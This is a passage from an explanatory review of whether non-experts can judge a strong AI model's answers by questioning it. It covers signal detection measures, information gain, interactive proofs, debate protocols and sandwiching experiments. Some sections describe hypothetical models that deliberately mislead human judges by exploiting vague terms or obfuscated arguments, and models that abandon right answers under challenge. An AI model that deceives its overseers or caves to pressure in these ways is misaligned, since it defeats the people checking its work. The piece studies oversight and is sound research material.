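# Does questioning a strong AI model help non-experts tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

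## What the question is and how the ability is measured

People ask AI models questions about medicine, law, tax and computer code that they could not answer themselves. The replies tend to read well whether or not they are right, and the person asking often has no independent way to check them. The person can, however, question the model further, for example by asking why an answer holds or where a figure comes from. Experiments can test whether this helps non-experts tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their results are harder to interpret than they seem, because a person who works with a good model will get many answers right without having any idea which of their answers are wrong.

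The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has put this question to researchers through its Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for work on aligning and controlling AI systems. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the part of the project's agenda on human supervision, lists it as one of eight sub-problems about systematic human error and divides it into three questions. Does being able to query a strong model help people tell whether its answers are accurate? Which queries work best? And do people tend to ask the questions with the highest expected information gain, meaning those that should reduce their uncertainty most on average across the possible replies?

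Here, a strong model is one that answers the questions at hand better than the person using it, a lay user with no expert knowledge of the subject. Query access means the user can ask the model their own questions as well as read its answer. AISI also assumes that each answer has a true quality that someone could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it immediately, and that developers use people's verdicts to train the model.

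### Why training depends on human judges

Developers train models partly by showing people several outputs and rewarding the ones people prefer. When a rater prefers a wrong answer, training makes similar wrong answers more likely. AISI gives the example that a judge who only reads a program may be unable to tell whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour in a system whose work people cannot efficiently judge.

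Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They discuss AI agents that do safety research, but the mechanism is general. If they are right, measuring a rater's ability to spot errors once is not enough, because that ability is specific to a particular model and declines as the model is trained on the rater's approval. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list "expertise-limited verification" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

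Much of this goes back to Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They expected advanced systems to give plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to see. A system could do this without intending to deceive, because one that learns from human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from them. They proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Its success depended on whether judges are "sufficiently good at discerning whether a debater is telling the truth". They wanted to test this with people in place of the models, using questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The wrong answer had to be plausible, and the judge had to be able to check something. If only the debaters have seen a coin flip, for example, the judge has nothing to check, so neither debate nor questioning can show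 who is telling the truth.

In an informal trial by Irving and Askell, two debaters argued before a lay judge about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal (roughly, whether an algorithm that can toss coins can solve more problems quickly). The judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The misunderstanding would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater could not see it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, and this fixed the problem. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that questions can inform both sides, since the judge gets a reply and the expert learns what the judge has not understood.

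Alignment researchers later named a broader version of this design sandwiching, because the model knows more than the participants but less than the experts who check the results. The participants try to reach the same verdicts as the experts, using whatever help the design allows. For example, people who cannot code might judge a program, or people who have read only a paper's abstract might judge answers about the whole paper. The experts take no part until the marking, because the aim is to learn what would happen where no expert exists. Bowman and colleagues in 2022, and later Recchia and colleagues, ran versions in which participants could question the model freely. The underlying problem is much older than AI. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract knows what she wants but cannot tell whether the clauses achieve it, and centuries of such dealings have produced no general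 solution.

### Accuracy, discernment and the table behind them

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the person's final answer is right. Deference is adopting the model's answer without testing it, and overreliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. Discernment, which some papers call discrimination, is how much more readily a person accepts the model's right answers than its wrong ones. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, when a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, about 80% of them are right. Calibration is easy to mistake for discernment, but someone who reports being 75% sure of every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has no discernment.

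All the measures except calibration come from one table, which sorts the model's answers by whether they are right and whether the person accepts them.

| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Hit | False alarm (overreliance) |
| The person rejects it | Miss | Correct rejection |

The labels come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers tell a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who take advice from AI. Papers differ on what counts as the signal. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with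 AI, treat the error as the signal, so a hit is an error caught. The measured discernment is the same either way.

The theory adds a way to separate discernment from response bias, which is a person's general readiness to accept answers. Suppose each answer gives the person some impression of how sound it is, and the person accepts any answer whose impression is above a certain threshold. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, though impressions vary widely. D-prime, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from right answers and the average from wrong ones, measured in standard deviations of that variation. At a d′ of 0, the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. At a d′ of 1, with the threshold midway between the averages, the person accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. Moving the threshold changes how many answers the person accepts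 but does not change d′. One calculates d′ by converting each acceptance rate into a position on the standard bell curve, then subtracting the position for wrong answers from the position for right ones.

The area under the curve (AUC) is calculated from graded ratings. It is the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, a study of how well people tell verified conspiracies from unverified ones, uses AUC because it draws on the whole rating scale and, unlike d′, doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution.

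Research on news shows why discernment and bias should be measured separately. *Bad News* is an online game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the available experiments on it and found that in all but two cases the game made players more sceptical without making them better at telling true headlines from false. Counting only the false headlines that players rejected would have made the game look successful. Similarly, Peh and colleagues point out that when people check an AI's work, a test that scores only the errors they catch rewards them for being suspicious.

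This doesn't mean that people lack discernment in general. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pools 303 estimates, and in 298 of them people rated true news as more accurate than false news. But news readers already know something about public affairs, while a lay user by definition knows less than a strong model, so the result may not carry over.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 75 right. Having two options keeps the arithmetic simple, since anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one. Ann accepts every answer. Ben accepts 80% of the model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Cara accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

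| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final score | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 60 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 70 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Cara | 67.5 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 82.5 | 1.53 | 0.86 |

(The AUC figures assume bell curves of equal width.) Ben has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and Ann has none, yet Ann scores five points more by accepting every answer. Ben rejects 15 right answers while catching 10 wrong ones. He accepts 75 answers, the same number as are right, but 15 of the ones he accepts are wrong.

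Ben would rank better than Ann on overreliance but worse on accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find a similar conflict in published research. When people with AI advice beat people alone but fall short of the AI alone, the result suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count the errors often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues propose splitting the loss in two. They compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and follows the AI equally often, but chooses the best occasions to do so. The gap between the two is the loss from poor discrimination. Whatever the ideal decision-maker could still gain by following the AI more or less often is the loss from misplaced reliance. Their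 baseline for a successful partnership is the better of the human alone and the AI alone, which with a strong model is Ann's score.

The formula for d′ doesn't work when an acceptance rate is exactly 100%, as both of Ann's are. The standard correction, which Peh and colleagues describe, adds a half to each count and one to each total. With 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, this correction gives Ann a d′ of about 0.4, even though she has tested nothing. If many participants in a study accept everything, the discernment it reports could come entirely from the correction.

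### When judgment beats deference

The condition for beating Ann is short enough to derive in full. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the person accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. With two options the person's accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b),

and deference scores p. The person does better than p only if the wrong answers they reject outnumber the right answers they reject:

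(1 − p) × (1 − b) > p × (1 − a).

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × (1 − a) gives

(1 − b) / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p).

A person does better than deferring to the model only if they reject wrong answers more than p/(1 − p) times as often as right ones, where p is the share of answers the model gets right. For a model that is right 75% of the time, this ratio must exceed 3. Ben rejects 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a ratio of 2, so he does worse than if he had deferred. Cara's ratio is 6, which is high enough.

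For a model that is right 95% of the time, the required ratio is 19. Cara, judging exactly as well as before, would now score 88.5, while always accepting the model's answer would score 95. Her judgment put her 7.5 points above deference with the weaker model but puts her 6.5 points below it with the stronger one. It stops helping and starts hurting at a model accuracy of about 86%. The required ratio is higher when there are more than two options, because rejecting a wrong answer no longer tells the person which one is right. If there are four options and the person guesses among the other three, the ratio triples, to 9 for the 75% model.

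The rule fits what people do with advice they cannot question. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments of skin lesions, headlines, deepfakes and other cases, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. The AI disagreed with the person in about a third of cases. In those cases, people rejected wrong advice 80% of the time and right advice 66% of the time, a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. Right advice outnumbered wrong advice by about 1.6 to 1 in these disagreements, so on the pooled figures people would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answer. Some datasets also had conditions in which the AI explained its judgment. Overall, the explanations did not clearly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is a reason not to assume that more words from a model help.

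*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* uses the prior odds and d′ to derive where to draw the line between accepting and rejecting in order to maximise accuracy. With his line there, Ben would accept 98% of the right answers and 94% of the wrong ones and score 75.3, so his best policy is to defer almost always. Cara, with the 95% model, would accept over 99% of the right answers and about 88% of the wrong ones and score 95.3. That is about a third of a point more than she would score by accepting every answer, and to place her line correctly she would need to know both how good the model is and how good she is.

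As models improve, the final score becomes a worse measure of how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones. A person can be clearly better than chance at spotting a strong model's errors and still lower the joint score by acting on that judgment. A team that only matches the model's score may include a careful judge or someone who accepts every answer.

The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. Peh and colleagues give a general version that multiplies the odds by the relative harm of the two mistakes. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose, the threshold for the 95% model drops from 19 to 1.9, which Cara easily passes.

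When ratings are used to train a model, a rater like Ann, who approves everything, also tells the developers nothing about which answers to discourage. Of 100 answers from the 95% model, Cara would reject 12.5, and 3 of those would be wrong. Only 24% of her rejections would be right, which is too few to treat them as final, but it is nearly five times the base rate of error, so they are useful for choosing which answers an expert should check. If her rejections are used that way, her discernment is worth having even where her score is below the model's.

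### The comparisons a study needs

Measuring the effect of questioning requires four scores on the same questions. The first is for people working alone, which shows whether the model really is stronger than they are. The second is for the model alone, which is also the score people would get by always accepting its answer. The third is for people who see the model's answer but cannot reply, which shows how well they can judge it from reading, their own background knowledge and surface cues such as a hesitant tone. The fourth is for people who see the answer and may also ask the model questions.

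To isolate the effect of questioning, a study has to compare people who can question the model with people who only read its answer. Suppose people alone score 55, the model alone scores 75, people who read its answer score 72, and people who can also question it score 74. Questioning then adds two points. Comparing the questioners with people alone would show a gain of 19 points, but 17 of those come from having the answer. Comparing them with the model alone would show a loss of one point and make questioning look useless. The datasets of Berger and colleagues include the first three measurements but not the fourth, because nobody in them could question the AI.

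Even a well-chosen pair of groups can differ in more than whether they question the model. Questioning takes time, and people who think for longer may judge better with or without a model, so readers should get as long as questioners. The model may also change its answer during a conversation, so that the two groups judge different answers. Irving and Askell showed the completed transcript of their second debate to new judges, mainly to hide tells such as a liar's pauses. Showing completed conversations to new judges could also separate the benefit of choosing one's own questions from the benefit of reading the replies to someone else's.

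The comparison has to use both acceptance rates, because a conversation can raise people's accuracy by making them accept every answer, right or wrong. Suppose Ben questions the model, finds it patient and articulate, and then accepts all its answers. His score rises from 70 to 75, but the number of the model's 25 errors he catches falls from ten to zero.

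## What questions can reveal in principle

Ben learned nothing from his conversation, because the model would have been just as patient and articulate if its answer had been wrong. A reply helps a user judge an answer only if the model is more likely to give that reply when the answer is right than when it is wrong, or the reverse. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2017) gives examples of useless questions from a version of the game Battleship, where players look for hidden ships on a grid. "Is the blue ship larger than itself?" is a well-formed question, but the reply is "no" on every possible board. Asking for the colour of a square is just as useless when the squares already uncovered determine it.

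### Expected information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty, in units called bits. For a claim that is true with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A claim that is 75% likely has 0.81 bits, one that is 95% likely has 0.29, and a certainty has none. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the reply, where each possible reply counts in proportion to its probability:

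EIG = H(before) − Σ P(reply) × H(after that reply).

The formula uses an average because the person has to choose the question before knowing the reply.

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, used this measure to train a language model to play Twenty Questions. With eight equally likely candidates, the player starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A yes/no question that is true of four candidates gains 1 bit, so three questions that each halve the remaining candidates are enough to find the target. Guessing one candidate by name gains only 0.54 bits. The measure ignores effort, however. Rothe and colleagues note that in Battleship it favours convoluted questions, such as asking for the length of the red ship plus ten times the length of the blue ship plus a hundred times the length of the purple ship, which combines three answers in one number.

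In both games, whoever replies is supposed to tell the truth. Rothe and colleagues assign zero probability to any reply that doesn't match the board. Someone who questions an AI model about its own answer can't assume the replies are true, since a model that gave a wrong answer may also answer the follow-up wrongly. To work out how informative a question is, the user would need to know how often the model gives each reply when its original answer is right and when it is wrong.

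### "Are you sure?" and asking again

Suppose a model has answered a two-option question, and its answer has a 75% chance of being right. The user asks "Are you sure?", and the model replies "yes" 95% of the time when its answer is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. All these figures are invented.

Alternatively, the user asks the original question again in a new conversation, leaving out their own guess, which may have swayed the model the first time. The model repeats its earlier answer 95% of the time if that answer was right and 50% of the time if it was wrong.

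| Question | Reply | Chance of this reply | Chance that the original answer is right, given this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Yes | 94% | 76% |
| "Are you sure?" | No | 6% | 60% |
| Asking again | Same answer | 84% | 85% |
| Asking again | Different answer | 16% | 23% |

Asking "Are you sure?" lowers the average entropy only from 0.811 to 0.806 bits. It never changes the user's decision, because the answer is still more likely right than wrong even after a "no". Asking the original question again lowers the entropy by about 0.18 bits, more than thirty times as much. Switching to the new answer when the two differ raises the user's accuracy from 75% to about 84%.

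The rule for beating deference leads to the same conclusion. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the share of wrong answers a person rejects must be more than three times the share of right ones. Someone who rejects an answer whenever the model expresses uncertainty rejects 10% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a ratio of 2. Someone who rejects it whenever the second answer differs rejects 50% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a ratio of 10.

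In the second case, the new answer is right 84% of the time, so the user could simply adopt it and ignore the old one. The improvement comes from asking in a better way. If the user repeated the same words in the same circumstances, a right answer followed by a wrong one would be as likely as a wrong answer followed by a right one. When two such answers to a two-option question differ, each has a 50% chance of being right. A model that repeats 95% of its right answers would then have to repeat 85% of its wrong ones. Asking again would gain about 0.02 bits and leave accuracy at 75%, though it would still show the user which answers are unreliable.

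### Information that doesn't change the choice

*Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) compares information gain with probability gain, which is the expected rise in the chance of choosing correctly. Probability gain is the probability of the most probable option after a reply, averaged over the possible replies, minus the probability of the most probable option beforehand. In the example above, "Are you sure?" has a probability gain of zero, and asking again has a probability gain of nearly 9 percentage points.

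The two measures can rank questions in opposite orders. Nelson and colleagues had people sort simulated plankton into two species after looking at one feature of each specimen. In one condition, 70% of specimens belonged to species A. Suppose a light claw occurs in 57% of species A and never in species B, while a yellow eye occurs in 24% of species B and never in species A. Looking at the claw gains 0.28 bits, because a light claw makes the viewer certain of A. But A was already the best guess, and it is still very slightly more likely than B if the claw is dark, so looking at the claw never changes the guess. Looking at the eye gains about half as much information, but every yellow eye changes the guess from A to B, which raises accuracy by 7 percentage points.

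Psychologists use the term information bias for valuing questions that shift beliefs without improving the choice, and Nelson and colleagues point out that anyone who maximises information gain will show it. Probability gain is the right measure when all correct choices are worth the same and all mistakes cost the same. (Which of the two people actually follow is a matter for the psychology of question asking, taken up later.)

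Information that doesn't change which answer the user should choose can still help them pick answers for an expert to check, as Cara's rejections could. Suppose the user again asks the question in a fresh conversation, with the same reply rates as before, but the model is right 95% of the time. If the second answer is different, the original is still 66% likely to be right, so the user should keep it, and the probability gain is zero. But the chance that the original is wrong has risen from 5% to 34%.

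### How a weak checker can catch a strong prover

So far the model's habits have been fixed and known. Complexity theorists study a harder case, in which the respondent is far more capable than the questioner and will say whatever gets its claim accepted. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. The procedure must be complete, which means that a prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, which means that no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

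The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* explains this with graphs, which are sets of numbered points joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs have the same structure by giving the renumbering. Showing that their structures differ is harder because a large graph has too many renumberings to check.

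A verifier can test a prover's claim that two graphs have different structures. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its numbering at random, shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. If the structures differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes one round half the time, and passes twenty rounds in a row less than once in a million attempts. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover tells the graphs apart.

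The prover must not be able to predict the questions. If it saw the coin in this test, it would reply correctly every time. The chapter also proves that a verifier who uses no randomness gains nothing from conversation that a written proof couldn't give, because the prover could work out every question in advance and hand over the transcript. A verifier who uses randomness can check any claim in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The coin has to stay hidden in this test, but every such proof has another version in which the verifier reveals each toss as it makes it, so long as the prover can't foresee the next one.

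### What an ordinary chat lacks

The graph test works because the ability it measures exists only if the claim is true. Very few everyday claims have a test like that. A user who wants to know whether two medicines interact can set a model many difficult tasks, but it could do most of them just as well if its answer about the medicines were wrong.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the theory to more realistic cases. It uses a single prover, and its verifier consults an outside source of judgments far fewer times than the size of the problem would suggest. But the construction behind it applies to problems already written out as circuits of simple logical operations, and nobody can write out an ordinary question about a lease or a rash that way.

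The classical setup also assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, which people don't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption. It describes a person who reviews a fixed model's answer and may make mistakes. It sets separate limits on wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting an answer, and it doesn't require the rounds of questioning to be independent. This is much closer to a real chat, but any guarantee then depends on how often the person errs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has off-the-shelf language models play both prover and verifier on expert questions, states explicitly that the formal guarantees do not carry over, so experiments have to test whether the verifier's verdict picks out the reliable answers.

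### Wrong answers that stay the same

A model may have learned something false and repeat it every time it is asked. It would repeat a right answer too, so asking again doesn't show whether the answer is right.

It is easy to overrate agreement for this reason. Suppose the user with the 75% model asks the question in five fresh conversations and gets the original answer each time. If the model had a 50% chance of repeating each wrong answer, independently in every conversation, the original answer would now be about 99% likely to be right. But suppose half of the model's wrong answers are fixed misconceptions that it always repeats, and it abandons the other half as soon as anyone asks again. One repeat would still match a wrong answer 50% of the time, but all five would match it just as often, so the original answer would be only about 82% likely to be right.

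Asking a different model may not solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems can share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are correlated. Their example is ten research papers by AI agents that all seem to show that a new model is safe. The papers are strong evidence if treated as independent, but hardly better than one paper if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

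### Replies that bend to the question

A model can also adapt its replies to the person asking. If it backs down whenever someone challenges it, its retreat carries no information. Users who don't realise this can end up worse off than if they had never asked. Suppose the model withdraws 40% of its answers under challenge, whether they are right or wrong, and the user switches to the other option each time. Accuracy falls from 75% to 55%. The expected information gain of a question is never negative for someone who knows the true reply rates, but a user who has the rates wrong can still lose by acting on the reply. (How often real models back down is a question for the experiments on particular kinds of request.)

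A model that aims to mislead is even harder to question, because it can give whichever reply a right answer would have produced. It can also exploit vague words. Suppose it claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. It puts three of them between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. When challenged on each range separately, it lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first, and 5 and 7 for the second. Each reply is fine by itself, but the model can count 5 in both ranges because it never specifies whether "between" includes the endpoints.

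Barnes and Christiano met this tactic in debates between people at OpenAI, and in 2020 they proposed cross-examination as a remedy. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about later attacks on the argument, so it can't fit its definition to them. If it always gives the same definition, either at least one of the two counts is false or the ranges overlap and the total includes 5 twice. If its definition changes, the judge can see the contradiction.

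A chat user can imitate this by putting the model's claim into several new conversations and asking in each what a key term covers. But the user has no expert opponent who knows which term to ask about. Cross-examination also exposes only inconsistent answers, so it misses errors the model makes consistently. AISI lists reproducing the benefit of cross-examination with human debaters as an open problem, partly because human debaters can't be saved and copied.

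### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Users can also ask the model to set out its reasoning and then check the steps they understand. This works badly when there are many steps. If a wrong answer rests on a hundred steps, one of them false, and the user can check only ten, picked at random, they find the error 10% of the time. With the 75% model, the check raises accuracy by only 2.5 points, even if the user never mistakes a good step for a bad one.

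In a debate between models, a capable opponent can point a non-expert judge to the bad step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one model defending a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer challenges one function, then one line that calls a software library, then the claim that the library's documentation matches the version in use. A human judge can check the version number without understanding the rest. The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), shows that with perfect play debate could settle any question in PSPACE, whereas direct judging can settle only claims that have a short proof the judge could check unaided.

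Perfect play requires that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In the same series of human debates, on physics puzzles, Barnes found that the dishonest side could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could say where. In this situation, called the obfuscated arguments problem, the honest debater can only tell the judge that some step must be false, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long but sound argument.

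Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with factoring. A computer can quickly establish that a huge number is not prime without finding its factors. If the number is the product of two large primes, finding them may take more computing than anyone has, and the RSA encryption system relies on this. A dishonest debater can argue that the number is prime by dividing all the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which.

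Having the model write out everything in a form people can check doesn't always work either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own computation is short.

### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The estimator doesn't have to refute any of them. Instead, the prover must pick a subclaim whose estimate it disputes and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The prover is rewarded only if it has the direction right, and the reward grows with the size of the estimator's error.

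Suppose that the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover does the same with ten further subclaims, the error shrinks to about one point. An obfuscated argument therefore helps the prover almost not at all, because the prover can't find the flaw either.

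A lay user can apply the same reasoning to a long explanation. Finding no mistakes is weak evidence that the explanation is right if the user wouldn't have noticed one. It makes more sense to estimate the chance that every step is right. If each of twenty steps independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is only 54%.

Some correct arguments also lose under this protocol. The honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be badly flawed, the balance of the evidence wouldn't reverse. A long proof that collapses if any one step fails is much less stable. An honest prover can win when a claim has a stable argument whose parts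 the prover can settle. Against a dishonest prover, an honest estimator can win on average with comparable computing effort, whether or not the argument is stable. An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the definition of stability that undermined the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

The estimator's guarantee holds only on average, so the protocol could still fail on a particular question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a successor in which, on every question, each side's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other side does. It also proves that if a protocol can use human judgments only by asking for them, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the number of levels in the argument. If the stability measure is 4, as in the drug example, five levels take on the order of a thousand queries. AISI's agenda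 lists a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants as future work.

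## Experiments in which people question the model freely

The most direct test of query access is to give people hard questions and let them ask a model whatever they like in a chat window. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran this test at the AI company Anthropic to try out the sandwiching design. Their 52-billion-parameter assistant is far less capable than current models, so its scores are of historical interest. But later researchers reused the design and disagree about what produced the result.

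### An early success

Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU contains four-option exam questions on subjects such as law and sociology. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading one would normally take 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model, which had been given the whole story.

Five people worked on each collection, answering 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. Without the model, one person in each group scored far higher than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and higher than the model itself. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, so the results come from four people per collection.

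| | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY, five minutes | 49% | 67% | 77% |

The model did best on its own when it reasoned through each question twenty times and answered from the reasoning that an automatic rating system scored highest. Without this method, it got 57% on MMLU and 59% on QuALITY. People who questioned the model beat its best score by about ten points on both, so they also did better than if they had just accepted its answers.

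Participants' confidence rose even more than their accuracy. On MMLU, it rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On QuALITY, it rose from 38% to 75%, close to their actual score.

These averages don't show whether people knew which of their answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues' pooled results, which combine the four participants' answers and give more weight to the confident ones, are a better guide. Pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 wrong answers on MMLU were therefore given with near certainty, as were about 11 of the 14 on QuALITY. Someone who sent only the low-confidence answers to an expert would have missed most of the errors.

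Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. They could therefore learn which ways of questioning worked and how often the model failed. This may not have affected the scores much, since accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

### What participants learned to ask

Participants kept notes on their strategies. On MMLU they came to trust the model's statements of fact and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for the answer. One participant said this helped to avoid being "primed into believing false answers". They also asked the model to work through problems step by step, and they put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions so that the model had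 no access to its earlier replies.

In one of the published conversations, a participant had to classify a clause in a land deed that allowed only single-family houses on plots of at least two acres. The participant first described the case without giving the options, and the model called the clause a restrictive covenant, which wasn't one of the options. After a reset, the participant asked for definitions of several options and then asked which would cover a limit on plot size. The model chose "negative covenant". After another reset, the participant asked the full question with all four options, and the model again chose "negative covenant", which was correct.

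This is a more careful way of asking again, but the participant still couldn't know how often the model would repeat a wrong answer. Replies within a single conversation were even harder to interpret. Participants were warned in the instructions that the assistant was reluctant to contradict itself, but they found that it readily accepted their corrections, including mistaken ones.

On QuALITY, participants asked the model for a quotation from the story that contained the answer, then searched the text for it. Even a paraphrase usually included a name or an unusual word that they could look up. This is a stronger check than any of the MMLU strategies, because a quotation the model invented won't be in the story. Searching didn't help with questions such as what the story's message was, where no single passage gives the answer and the model often made things up.

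Participants chose their own questioning strategies, so the experiment can't show which ones worked. But Bowman and colleagues noticed that fairly simple strategies led the model to argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when tested alone. Some of the gain therefore came from getting better answers out of the model, which people can do without being able to recognise bad ones.

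### Filling in what people already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a pattern that doesn't fit successful cross-examination. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation at least once. On QuALITY, neither the number of messages nor the number of resets was clearly related to accuracy.

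An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. The difference on MMLU was larger in the replication (3.6 messages against 5.8), and QuALITY again showed no difference.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants used their own answers on the MMLU questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People who did this could score higher than either they or the model would alone, without working out from a conversation that the model was wrong.

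By a rough calculation, this strategy could score about 76%, close to the 75% that Bowman's participants scored. Suppose people either know an MMLU answer or guess among the four options. To score 57% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the others correctly. If they keep the answers they know and take the model's answer for the rest, and the model is right on 57% of those, which is its overall score when asked plainly, they add another 33 points to their 43.

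The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate than usual on questions that people couldn't answer, while careful questioning probably offset this by raising its accuracy. The strategy could still account for the whole gain on MMLU, but it helps less as models improve, because a person's knowledge adds nothing once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

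The message counts don't strongly support this reading, because people probably sent more messages about the questions they found hard, and they would have got more of those wrong anyway. The statistical tests also treat about 400 conversations as independent, although they came from four people who all worked on the same 100 questions. To find out whether more questioning helps or hurts, an experimenter would have to randomly assign how many messages each person may send.

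Prior knowledge can't explain the QuALITY result, since nobody knew the stories in advance. Participants beat the model by as much on QuALITY as on MMLU, perhaps because they could check its replies against the text. That is encouraging for people who have a relevant document, such as a lease or a medical report, but it provides little evidence about cases where the model is the only source.

### Questions people could not answer themselves

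Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on questions that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two options each. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants stated how likely each option was to be correct, questioned the model for as long as they wanted, and then stated their probabilities again. They were not allowed to use the web. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

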